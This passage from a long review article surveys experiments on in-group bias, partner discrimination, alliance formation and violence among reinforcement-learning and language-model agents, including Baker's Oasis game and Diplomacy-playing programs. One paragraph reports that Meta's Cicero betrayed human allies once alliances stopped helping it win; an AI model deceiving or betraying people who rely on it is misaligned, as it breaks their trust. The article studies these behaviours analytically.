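| 220 | 60 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2,200 | 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both estimates approach the same value, but the estimate for the familiar colour gets there sooner. If agents of different colours never meet, the estimate for outsiders stays at zero. Actual agents also choose whom to approach, so an early preference can delay the exchanges that would correct it.

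The agents might have preferred their own colour because they earned more with their own kind. This would have happened if red agents had settled on collecting green resources and blue agents on collecting red ones. To rule this out, Köster and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one resource colour in each episode, so the groups could not develop separate customs.

### What kind of contact helps

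The bias was very high when a wall separated the two colours, even though they could see each other. In another layout, seven of eight small cells held at most one agent of each colour, so most available partners were outsiders. The bias then disappeared, except where the two colours never shared a game. It was also smaller when the researchers made the groups look more alike by colouring them two shades of purple.

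A further experiment tested whether agents could tell outsiders apart. Each agent carried one distinctive pixel, and each colour group included one bad partner that froze both agents for longer than usual after an exchange. Agents learned to avoid the bad partner in both groups when the freeze was very long, and in neither group when it was short. When the freeze was of intermediate length, they recognised the bad partner more reliably in their own group than among outsiders.

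Group bias was higher in runs where this difference was larger. The correlation was 0.63 across 13 runs and 0.58 across a second set of 13 where the pixel was darker and harder to see. An agent that knows one blue partner is bad, but not which one, has a reason to be wary of all of them. But lack of experience with outsiders could also have caused both the confusion and the bias. Thirteen runs are also too few to measure the link precisely.

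These agents inherited nothing, and neither colour could gain by beating the other, so group bias can arise without a coalition instinct or competition between groups. Humans may still have such an instinct, because several causes can produce the same behaviour.

The experiment doesn't show hostility either. The agents had no means of attack, and the choice test only measured which of two partners they preferred. In the calculation above, an agent that values red partners at 0.89 and blue ones at 0.45 would choose a red partner if both were near, but would still gain by dealing with a blue one if no red one was available.

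The results agree with the contact hypothesis in psychology, which holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when they collaborate on equal terms. Conditions in the simulation were nearly ideal for this, since exchanges with outsiders were as rewarding as exchanges with insiders and no agent could avoid outsiders permanently. Where contact is harmful, agents that learn this way would probably come to avoid outsiders, as they did the bad partners.

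Other agents' bias can also limit contact between groups. Köster and colleagues trained some agents with equal numbers of both colours, then placed them among already biased agents. The newcomers dealt more with their own colour, because an exchange also depends on whom the others approach.

### Choosing partners by colour

In the red and blue experiment, colour did not predict how good a partner would be. When a visible feature such as colour has correlated with partner quality, a learner may use it as a shortcut for judging individuals. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it requires no dislike of the group.

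In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a boat race. Six players, two to a boat, cross a river eight times to reach apples. A player can paddle, which works well only if the partner paddles too, or flail, which is safe but slow. The payoffs are those of a Stag Hunt. Each player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it throughout the eight races, so others can remember who paddled.

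The researchers trained one agent at a time among partners that either always paddled or always flailed. Half the partners were purple and half were teal, but one colour had more paddlers than the other. After a billion steps, they froze the agent's weights and moved the agent to a new community where colour was unrelated to paddling.

They then measured whether it chose partners by conduct or by colour. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the shares of races in which the agent's partner was a purple paddler or a purple flailer, and t⁺ and t⁻ the same for teal. The discrimination index is

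D = |p⁺ − p⁻| + |t⁺ − t⁻| − |p⁺ − t⁺| − |p⁻ − t⁻|

An agent that always chooses purple partners, half of them paddlers, has p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5 and an index of −1. An agent that chooses only paddlers, split evenly between the two colours, has p⁺ = t⁺ = 0.5 and an index of +1.

A well-informed agent would choose by colour in the first race, when it knows nothing else, and by behaviour in the last. The trained agents still chose mainly by colour in the last race, although this earned them less. They discriminated by colour more when it had been a stronger predictor of paddling during training. Agents with a memory did only a little better than those without one.

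Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give two reasons why agents choose partners by colour rather than conduct. Choosing by conduct is hard to learn because an agent has to watch several boats at once and remember the badges of those who paddled. Choosing by colour also reinforces itself, because an agent that mostly picks purple partners gets little experience with good teal ones.

A visual aid worked better than memory. The researchers put a crown on any player that had paddled at least 75 per cent of the time in the last race. When the crown stayed visible until the next choice of partners, agents chose mainly by how players had behaved in that race. The exception was agents from communities where colour had predicted paddling perfectly, so the crown had added no information during training.

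The agents kept their bias when they moved to a community where it no longer helped them. But their weights were frozen, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have lasted through further training. The agents passed over partners of one colour but never attacked them.

Language models can form similar shortcuts. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models assigned tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in any relevant way. The models relied too heavily on early results and tried too few alternatives, so they began giving different groups different tasks. Their assignments were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse. Rewarding the models for exploration reliably reduced the problem, while most other remedies had little effect.

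### Language-model agents with group labels

Language models also learn about groups from human text before they interact with any partner. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" and found biases similar to those in people. Because writing something hostile about outsiders is different from acting against them, researchers have also given models decisions to make.

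Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, placed 20 agents in two groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Lee ran the experiment with six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

The agents trusted both groups equally when the prompts did not show the other agent's label, but all six models treated their own group better when the prompts did show it. Qwen3 showed the strongest effect. It responded neutrally to outsiders 30 percentage points more often than to insiders, and it complimented and cooperated with insiders more.

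These agents could have harmed outsiders' reputations, but none of the models criticised or gossiped more when labels were visible. The totals don't show whether the few negative acts shifted towards outsiders, but the main change was that agents withheld kindness. Favouritism also did not increase significantly in any model when Lee made cooperation scarce by limiting each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns.

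Favouritism can also affect whose answers an agent accepts. In Lei, Wang and colleagues' *Truth or Tribe* (2026), agents with written personas answered a question and then received two different wrong answers from other agents. Those that had first answered correctly were more likely to switch to the answer from the agent with a persona similar to their own than to the other answer. Removing the persona descriptions nearly eliminated this difference.

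### When the outsiders are human

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran an allocation experiment modelled on Tajfel's. They randomly assigned 64 agents, all using GPT-4o mini, to two groups. Each agent repeatedly divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 treated both about equally, and lower columns favoured the one in the chooser's own group. In one table, column 1 gave the insider 19 points and took 14 from the outsider, while column 7 took two from each. The chooser neither gained nor lost points.

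The researchers varied how much the outsider lost when the insider gained. They also ran a version in which they told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The last two columns of the table below show the average column that agents chose.

| Outsider's loss per point the insider gains | Outsiders are agents | Outsiders are human |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
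| About ½ | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages in the all-agent version were between 6.5 and 6.9. Agents therefore favoured insiders over other agents in every table, but showed no significant bias against those they believed to be human. In the all-agent version, the bias grew over repeated trials.

Outsiders could lose points in this experiment, so the bias went further than giving them a smaller gift. But an agent that mainly maximised outsiders' losses would have chosen column 1 every time. The bias was weakest where outsiders lost most for each point that insiders gained, which fits favouritism better than hostility. The agents imposed losses on outsiders when this helped insiders, but every option that hurt an outsider also helped an insider, so the experiment could not show whether they would harm outsiders without that benefit.

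Wang and colleagues attribute the result in the human condition to a norm, learned from text, that restrains agents when they believe they are dealing with people. When the researchers undermined that belief, the bias returned. It is difficult to say whom the agents saw as "us", because their profiles described them as students at a boarding school. The human condition also replaced an arbitrary division with a meaningful one. The experiment shows that this model treated those it believed to be human fairly, but not that it identified with other AI systems.

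### Copying what the group does

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, suspected that such experiments exaggerate the effect of labels because agents lose nothing by giving. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in societies that mostly had eight agents, split into groups with arbitrary names. The agents played ten rounds in which they divided points between a member of their own group and an outsider. They then made separate one-off decisions, some with the record of those rounds visible and some without.

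Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's, out of ten. When agents had to give all ten points away, a label with no history produced a median difference of about 6 among the 12 models with a sizeable effect. When they could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about 2. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide unequally. Without a history, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points.

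When giving meant a loss for the giver, past behaviour mattered more than the group label. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, showing the models the record of earlier rounds raised favouritism by roughly 3.5 to 8 points. The effect extended to strangers who had a familiar label but had not taken part in those rounds. It was less robust in smaller models, and in GPT-4.1 mini it disappeared when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose.

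To find out what agents learned from the record, Chen replaced it with one of three invented histories. Each group favoured itself in the first, everyone split points equally in the second, and the agent's own group favoured the other group in the third. The table shows how much four of the models favoured their own group afterwards. A negative number means the agent gave more to the outsider.

| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Equal splits | Own group favoured outsiders |
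|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.7 | 0.9 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All 15 OpenAI models favoured outsiders after watching their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed rather than acting on a fixed attachment to their group. GPT-6 Astra had almost always split points equally in the live rounds, so its record contained almost only equal splits to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 was a different kind of exception, because it copied generosity to outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards insiders.

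For some models, an individual's record outweighed the group's. In another invented history, each group favoured its own members, but one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. These agents had a clear log of who had given what, so conduct was easier to follow than in the boat race.

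### How much does a bare label do?

Wang and colleagues describe group bias as an intrinsic tendency that a label is enough to trigger. Chen attributes most of a label's apparent effect to decisions in which the agent gives up nothing. The two studies' results for GPT-4o mini allow a direct comparison. In Chen's tests of that model, a bare label produced 2.7 points of favouritism when the agent had nothing to lose by giving and 1.5 when it could keep points. A label therefore had some effect in both studies, but they disagree about its size and cause.

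Two features of the January experiment may have strengthened the effect. Agents read in the prompt that their own final outcome depended on how others allocated points, so they may have favoured members of their own group as a way to get points in return. Agents also kept notes on earlier trials. Chen found that GPT-4o mini showed 4.5 points of favouritism when its history contained only its own past choices favouring its group, so the growing bias that Wang and colleagues observed could come partly from agents repeating their earlier choices.

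Models may also recognise Tajfel's experiment and reproduce its known result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares the familiar version of the task with an altered one, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Favouritism was about 40 per cent lower in the altered version, which suggests that recognition explains some of it. When assigned no personality, the model refused to divide the points in 24 per cent of trials of one familiar version, so an average over the remaining answers leaves out many cases. Recognition cannot easily explain Chen's results with reversed histories, because a model repeating the textbook result would have favoured its own group.

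The effect of a label varies widely between models. In Chen's free-giving task, a label alone produced 9.6 points of favouritism in GPT-5.6 Terra and none in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. A result from GPT-4o mini alone is therefore weak evidence about language models in general. To find out how much of the January experiment's result depends on the label, researchers could repeat it on several models, with an option to keep points and no mention of the agent's own outcome.

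## How learning agents form coalitions, and what a rival group changes

Agents that favour their own colour do not necessarily attack agents of other colours, and the attackers in Gathering had no allies. To study joint attacks, an experimenter can assign teams in advance or let agents choose their own allies. A joint attack by an assigned team shows at most that agents can learn to fight together. Letting agents choose their allies can also show what leads them to form coalitions.

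Researchers use the word "coalition" whether or not the agents face an enemy. In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), coalitions are squads within one army in the war game StarCraft. For example, two soldiers draw enemy fire while others attack. In *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ševčík (2026) trained two knights and two archers to hold off zombies, and notes that four agents are too few to split into coalitions in the game-theoretic sense. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models language-model agents that choose partners for a task and care only about who is in their own coalition. The designers chose the enemy in the first two studies, and the third has no enemy.

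### Teams that the designer assigns

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a battle game for two teams of five. The players have different strengths: a mage hits hard but dies easily, a warrior absorbs damage, a hunter slows and traps enemies, a rogue strikes at close range, and a priest heals but cannot attack. A kill earns the team one point, or two if the victim dies in the strip at its own end of the map. A team wins by reaching 20 points ahead of its opponent, and the game is a draw if neither has won after 300 turns.

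The researchers trained teams with six learning methods and tested them against three teams that followed hand-written rules. After 40 million game steps, all six lost on points. They took between 51 and 166 million steps to first win half their games, and after 250 million the best won 579 out of 600. In 84 per cent of that team's kills, at least two teammates helped by dealing damage or healing on the turn of the kill.

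The attacks were less coordinated than this figure suggests. Each member has one powerful ability that takes 30 turns to recharge. An expert human controlling all five members used 89 per cent of these abilities within four turns of another member using theirs. The best learned team managed 57 per cent, about what chance would produce. When the researchers replaced one member with an agent trained by another learning method, the other four stood almost exactly where they always did, and the team nearly always did worse. Members of stronger teams did build on each other's actions, for instance by doing more damage to enemies that their hunter had slowed. But members seem mostly to have learned habits that fit together, and to adjust little to an unfamiliar partner.

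None of this shows that competition made the agents inclined to gang up. Each agent's observations identified the others as allies or enemies, and no agent could change sides. Training rewarded victories, kills and damage. The game is also zero-sum between the teams, so peace could not leave both better off than fighting. Even so, teams learned to hide near their starting positions until Hawili and colleagues penalised it.

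Knowing who the enemy is doesn't produce joint attacks either. The researchers also had a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, control each member of a team separately. Almost all its moves were legal, but it won none of its 90 games against the other teams and made only five kills. Its agents stayed far apart and rarely attacked at the same time. They tested only one small model, with no memory of earlier turns, so larger models may do better.

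### Why two players gain by allying against a third

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) shows why it is hard for an agent without a team to find an ally it can trust, even when an alliance would benefit both partners. When two of three players combine against the third in a zero-sum game, the game between the two partners is no longer zero-sum and can be a social dilemma, which the researchers call an alliance dilemma. They generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games at random and found that 54 per cent contained one.

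Their main example is a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of their original chips to another player or discards it. When all the original chips are gone, the player who has received the most wins a payoff of 1, and players who tie for the lead share it. Players can't keep their own chips, so they need gifts to get ahead.

Suppose that Ann and Ben have each promised the other one chip and will discard the rest, while Cal discards everything. Their payoffs depend on who keeps the promise:

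| Ann | Ben | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Cal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Gives | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Gives | Discards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discards | Gives | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discards | Discards | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

If both keep their promises, they split Cal's third of the payoff. But if Ben gives, Ann gets 1 by cheating and only ½ by giving. If Ben cheats, she gets ⅓ by cheating too and nothing by giving. Ann and Ben therefore both have greed and fear as motives to cheat. This example narrowly fails the earlier definition of a social dilemma, because a pair that took turns cheating each other would average ½ each, as much as a pair that cooperated. Hughes and colleagues treat the condition it fails as less important, since learners failed to form alliances whether or not a game met it.

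In one experiment, three agents each learned only from their own payoff. They soon stopped giving gifts, and the games ended in three-way draws. The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that copied whatever the first agent did. The first agent learned to give, and the two shared the win. Independent learners could keep up an alliance with a partner that reliably returned favours, but they did not form one on their own.

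Greed is not necessary for this failure. In another of their games, Matching, each of three players picks one of two actions, say heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get ½ each. If all three match, each gets ⅓. Suppose Cal always picks heads. Ann and Ben would do best by both picking tails, which leaves Cal with nothing. But if Ben picks tails with probability x, Ann's average payoffs are:

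- Tails: x/2
- Heads: x/2 + (1 − x)/3

Heads is better for Ann unless Ben is certain to pick tails. Learners that move gradually towards higher payoffs therefore drift to heads, and in the simulations they did so from every starting point except the alliance. Cal could keep a third of the winnings by never changing his choice.

### Contracts and punishment

Hughes and colleagues then let agents make contracts in the Gifting game. On each turn, an agent could propose a partner and an action for each of them. If two agents' proposals matched, both had to take the agreed actions. Two agents with this ability consistently shared the win and shut out a third that lacked it. When all three had it, they competed to be in the winning pair, and their rewards fluctuated throughout training.

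In a second version, agents could break their promises. An agent that did not keep a promise within six turns lost 1 point of reward, more than the ½ that Ann could gain by cheating. With this penalty alone, agents would mostly learn not to sign anything, because early in training they act at random and break many promises. The researchers therefore made them propose randomly chosen contracts some of the time. Agents first learned to sign agreements not to give each other chips, and later agreements to exchange them. Eventually two agents shared the win while the third got nothing. Agents gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some still broke their promises.

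*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of research at DeepMind, describes agents that learned to form teams through a formal negotiation procedure. The agents divided the gains roughly in line with power indices, which measure how much a coalition depends on each member.

In these experiments, competition gave the agents a motive to combine against someone, but that was not enough while they had no reason to trust each other. The researchers supplied the institution that made alliances possible. The third player in Gifting loses because the other two exclude it, without attacking it, and any of the three could be the one excluded.

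### Alliances that grow out of concern for others

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) got agents to form alliances without contracts by changing the rewards they learned from. Before each training episode, Baker randomly divided the agents into groups, some with only one member. Each agent then learned from a randomly weighted average of its own reward and those of its group-mates.

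A Prisoner's Dilemma with Baker's payoffs shows what this does. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2, and mutual defection earns each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 4, and the cooperator loses 2. Suppose Ann puts weight w on her own reward and 1 − w on Ben's, and that Ben cooperates. Her training reward is 2 if she cooperates and

4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2

if she defects. Defecting is better only if w is above ⅔. The threshold is the same if Ben defects. Ann should therefore cooperate in some episodes and defect in others, depending on how much of Ben's reward she shares.

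The agents also saw the weights with random noise added, and the amount of noise varied between agents. An agent that does not know whether its partner has a stake in its success has to judge by the partner's behavior. Baker expected agents trained under this uncertainty to learn to respond to each other, and tested them afterwards in the original game, where they knew they shared no rewards.

Agents trained only on their own rewards defected throughout. Agents trained with random, uncertain preferences cooperated with each other, but defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity never appeared when group members shared rewards equally and without uncertainty, which is close to how designers usually train assigned teams.

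In a three-player version, two agents played at a time while the third watched. Agents learned to cooperate more with strangers they had seen cooperate than with those they had seen defect. They were less reliable when they had to remember what several partners had done over many turns.

Baker next tested whether agents would form lasting pairs. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose another agent or sit out the round. Two that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Suppose Alice and Bob are partners and Eve invites Alice to switch. If Alice accepts while Bob still chooses her, she gets 3 (2 from the new pair and 1 from Bob's choice) and Bob loses 2. Agents that had trained selfishly formed no pairs and earned nothing. Those that had trained with Baker's method formed pairs that often lasted nearly the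 whole episode.

### Two against one in the Oasis

Baker's last experiment, Oasis, comes closest to coalitional violence. Three agents share one source of food in a simulated physical world. Each starts with 20 units of health and loses one per step. The food restores a total of 2.1 to 2.7 units per step, enough to keep two agents alive but not three. An agent can also attack a nearby rival, which reduces the rival's health by 5 units. An agent earns 1 for every step it survives and loses 100 when it dies, then returns after 100 steps.

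Selfishly trained agents died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. Agents trained with uncertain preferences earned more and died less often, but one agent suffered most of the deaths, up to 90 per cent of those in an episode when uncertainty in training was high. Baker concludes that two agents had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third away from the food.

All the agents faced the same shortage and had the same means of attack. Those that had learned only from their own rewards fought without lasting allies, while those that had sometimes shared others' rewards combined against a victim. Being able to cooperate let them exclude another agent together, much as cooperation within groups has to come before raiding in Mullon and Lehmann's model. Agents trained to care about some others can therefore still harm the rest.

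Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary. He measured how deaths were distributed, not how often two agents attacked the same victim, and an agent might starve because two others keep it from the food, without a coordinated attack. Training also contributed to the coalitions. Baker's program grouped the three agents as one group of three, a pair and a loner, or three loners, with equal probability. In about a third of training episodes, two agents therefore had a stake in each other's survival and the other agent was left out. The agents still had to work out who would ally with whom in the test, where none of them shared rewards.

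Evolution can also give learning agents some concern for others. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined reinforcement learning with multilevel selection and produced cooperative tendencies, but not coalitions against a victim.

### The missing raiders

No published experiment appears to show learning agents without assigned teams forming a lasting group and jointly attacking members of another group. In Oasis, two agents form a lasting pair, but their victim is a single agent with no group of its own.

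Programs that play the board game Diplomacy form military alliances. Seven players fight for control of a map, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) explains that each wants to win alone but needs allies to gain an advantage, because the players start out roughly equal. Meta's program Cicero negotiated with human players in ordinary language. According to *AI Deception* (2023), transcripts of its games show that it betrayed its allies when the alliances no longer helped it win. Another Meta program, Diplodocus, played a version in which players can communicate only through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which it moved into one of Austria's home territories early in the game. Diplodocus used such moves to signal cooperation, although players would often see them as acts of war.

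These alliances meet the test for joint harm, since allies coordinate attacks that none of them could win alone. But the rules reward conquest, and the allies are separate players who expect the alliance to end. They choose targets by position on the board and can attack former allies, so their behavior is closer to opportunism than to hostility between lasting groups.

Two recent studies of language-model agents use the word "tribes" for groups of agents competing for limited capacity, not groups attacking each other. In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit from a system with limited capacity. They fell into three tribes by behaviour: aggressive (27 per cent), conservative (25 per cent) and opportunistic (48 per cent). Johnson (2026) found in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that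 opposing tribes formed spontaneously and made overload less likely when the resource was scarce. In both studies, the harm came from too many agents requesting capacity at once.

*TerraLingua* (2026) gave agents more scope for violence. It placed 20 language-model agents without assigned teams in a virtual world where they could share energy or steal it from a neighbour, and died if they ran out. Food was scarce in most versions. Antagonistic acts were rare, and agents showed altruism, such as sharing energy, in every version. In one exchange, two agents stole from each other and traded warnings until one left. Agents also posted notices, some of which ordered everyone to report to a command post or face "decisive action", while others called for independence. Such threats could precede a raid but are not evidence of one. The paper attributes the rarity of conflict to training that makes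 language models cooperative, so the result is a poor guide to agents that learn without human text.

A better test would need at least four agents, so that two pairs could form, and each agent would need to be able to harm any other. Each should learn from its own reward, without labels marking allies or enemies. Experimenters could then swap members between the groups to see whether attackers keep targeting the same individuals or switch to whoever is now in the rival group. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (Sharan, 2024) offers a possible starting point, since it adapts a four-player game of temporary alliances and betrayal for learning agents. The game would still need lasting groups and a reason for one group to attack another.

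### Does a rival group make insiders cooperate?

Once agents belong to groups, a rival group could change how they treat their own side. Many theories of human conflict predict that an outside threat unites a group, but Silva and Mace found that donations fell during riots in Northern Ireland.

Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, tested the idea in a simulated world where agents search for food. The agents remember places and acquaintances and update their expectations of how well each plan will work. But they choose from actions that the researchers wrote in advance, rather than learning a policy through reinforcement learning.

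The researchers also built in the agents' motives. Each agent needs food, freedom from pain, belonging, certainty and a sense of competence. Helping others satisfies the need for belonging. A successful attack gives the largest boost to competence, but attacking a friend sharply reduces the attacker's sense of belonging. Each agent rates others from −1 to 1. In the most hostile version, agents started with ratings of about −0.9 for members of the other group, so attacking an outsider reduced their sense of belonging only slightly.

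The researchers ran each version nine times. With only one group, agents fought mostly at the beginning and then settled into pairs of close friends. With a second, hostile group on the map, fighting increased and shifted towards outsiders, which the initial ratings almost guaranteed. Even so, the groups lived in peace most of the time. The violence was mostly individual, and a fight usually began when a lone agent low on certainty and competence met an outsider. In four of the nine runs, friendly contact developed between the groups, typically when a lonely agent had nobody else nearby. Milder initial ratings of about −0.5 led to fewer fights and more friendly contact.

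Agents formed more friendships within their own group when a rival was present. Volkmer and Alsabah explain that the agents had to move around more to find food and avoid enemies, which split up pairs and brought agents into contact with more of their own side. This mechanism differs from rallying against a threat. The second group also increased the number of agents on the map, so a single larger group competing for the same food might have had a similar effect.

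### Repeated play and group competition

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, looked for an effect they call super-additive cooperation. According to a theory of human cooperation, repeated interactions and competition between groups reliably sustain cooperation when combined, but neither does so alone.

Six agents, all running on the same language model, played Prisoner's Dilemma matches under neutral names for the two actions. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points each and mutual defection 1. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator earned nothing. Either player could end a match early. The researchers ran five tournaments for each model under each of three conditions:

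- **Repeated play.** Every agent played every other, with no teams, for a total of 15 matches.
- **Group competition.** The agents formed two teams of three and played only members of the other team, for a total of nine matches.
- **Both.** The agents had teams but played everyone, for a total of 15 matches.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves. "First moves" covers only the opening round of each match, when agents did not know their opponent's identity or team.

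| Model | Moves counted | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | All | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| Qwen3 | First moves | 27 | 26 | 39 |
| Phi4 | All | 21 | 13 | 43 |
| Phi4 | First moves | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| Cogito | All | 50 | 59 | 55 |
| Cogito | First moves | 61 | 71 | 65 |

Combining repeated play with group competition produced the most cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi4, as the theory predicts. Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone. It also did worst on questions about the game, and Tonini and Galke suspect that it did not understand the game well enough to play strategically. The results for first moves are less certain because the 95 per cent intervals overlap. For Qwen3, they run from 20 to 34 per cent under repeated play alone and from 31 to 47 per cent under the combination.

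When both conditions applied, agents cooperated more with teammates than with outsiders. The gap was widest in Phi4 and narrowest in Cogito. Tonini and Galke attribute most of the rise in cooperation to matches between teammates and interpret it as the effect of an external enemy.

A simpler possible explanation is that the agents were following their instructions. Those in the repeated-play condition were told to maximise their personal score, those in group competition their group's score, and those in the combined condition both. Two cooperating teammates earn their team 6 points, a cooperator and a defector earn 5, and two defectors earn 2, so cooperating with a teammate always earns the group more than defecting. Against an outsider, only the agent's own points count towards its team, so defecting always earns more. An agent that followed the instruction to maximise group points would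 therefore favour insiders even without any hostility to outsiders.

The overall rates are also hard to compare because teammates met only in the combined condition, where they played each other in six of the 15 matches. Suppose that all matches were equally long and that Phi4 agents cooperated with outsiders 13 per cent of the time, as they did under group competition. If they cooperated with teammates in 88 per cent of moves, the overall rate would be 43 per cent, with no change in how they treated outsiders. First moves are hard to compare for a similar reason. Agents did not know whom they faced, but two in five opponents were teammates, so an agent concerned with the group score had more reason to start by cooperating.

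Researchers could test this more fairly by giving a team a shared score and having its members play each other, once with a rival team and once without. If teammates cooperated just as much without the rival, the shared goal would explain their cooperation. Until researchers run that comparison, the evidence that language-model agents cooperate with teammates when told to maximise a group score is stronger than the evidence that a rival group makes them cooperate.

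## Simulated populations in which agents reproduce and die

Evolutionary explanations of coalitional violence require that animals that attack their neighbours leave more surviving offspring than animals that don't, and that the offspring inherit the tendency. Most of the learning agents described so far have no offspring, but other researchers have built populations whose members reproduce and die. A few of these populations, such as the one in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), use language-model agents, but the agents described below all start without any training on human text.

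### What ordinary training leaves out

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes how evolution slowly shapes what an animal finds pleasant or painful, while learning quickly adjusts its behaviour to get more pleasure and less pain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer sets the reward and nothing passes from parent to child. The claim that selection can maintain a tendency that harms those who have it may therefore not apply there, because a learner would usually unlearn a harmful tendency.

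Death is less permanent in training than in nature. An agent hit in Gathering comes back after a set time, and an agent that dies in Baker's Oasis returns after 100 steps. Under the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, each killing gives the attackers an advantage in later contests by weakening their neighbours. In training, that advantage ends when the victim returns or the game restarts. The victim also keeps its policy and can learn to avoid the next attack.

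Kinship matters when fighting is a sacrifice, because the genes of an animal that dies for its group can still spread if its relatives benefit. Learners with separate networks and separate rewards have no relatives, so a sacrifice brings them nothing. Sharing one network among all the agents doesn't solve this, because attackers and victims then update the same policy, and a warlike policy cannot spread at the expense of a peaceful one.

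Choi and Bowles's simulation also requires groups that stay different and can replace each other. Many training programs draw players at random for each game, which removes such differences. In training, a losing team also normally starts the next game at full strength, whereas in the simulation the winners' children replace the dead.

### Killing that nobody rewarded

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) gave their agents no rewards or tasks. The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and a material called biomass. An agent that has collected enough can produce a child, which receives a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network. Agents don't learn during their lives, so behaviour changes only because some networks leave more copies than others.

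An attack kills every agent in the three-by-three block of cells in front of the attacker. The victims' resources fall to the ground, where the attacker can eat them. The researchers compared agents that could see the cells around them with blind agents, on maps of four sizes. The table gives averages over four runs, but leaves out one run on the smallest map in which the blind agents died out.

| Cells per side | Sighted population | Sighted: share of actions that were attacks | Sighted: kills per attack | Blind: share of actions that were attacks | Blind: kills per attack |
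|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,092 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 1.1% | 0.86 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| 512 | 16,345 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 6.5% | 0.24 |

Sighted agents attacked rarely but accurately, and this hardly changed as the population grew almost sixtyfold. Map size mattered much more for blind agents, which attacked more often on larger maps but made fewer kills per attack. On the two smaller maps, their results varied widely between runs, and in two runs they averaged slightly more than one kill per attack. Bejjani and colleagues noticed that blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where even a random attack can hit someone, so a high kill rate doesn't always show skill.

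These runs can't separate the effect of population from that of space, because the researchers increased the starting population in proportion to the map's area. In another experiment, they varied only the starting population, from 128 to 8,192 agents on the same map. The populations reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps, and the starting number had no significant effect on foraging or survival. Agents in that experiment could not attack, so it provides no evidence about violence.

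When attacks were half as strong as usual, a single blow no longer killed a healthy agent. Agents then evolved to attack less often, killed fewer victims per attack and reached larger populations. Halving the strength again made little further difference. Violence in these populations therefore depended on how effective it was, much as it did among learners in Gathering, but here the effect came from selection rather than learning.

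The study shows individual predation, not coalitional violence. Agents inherit a colour that others can see, so attackers could in principle have spared their relatives, but Bejjani and colleagues did not test whether they did. The rules also give newborns some protection from their parents, because a child appears directly behind its parent, outside the reach of the parent's attack.

### Ravens and starlings

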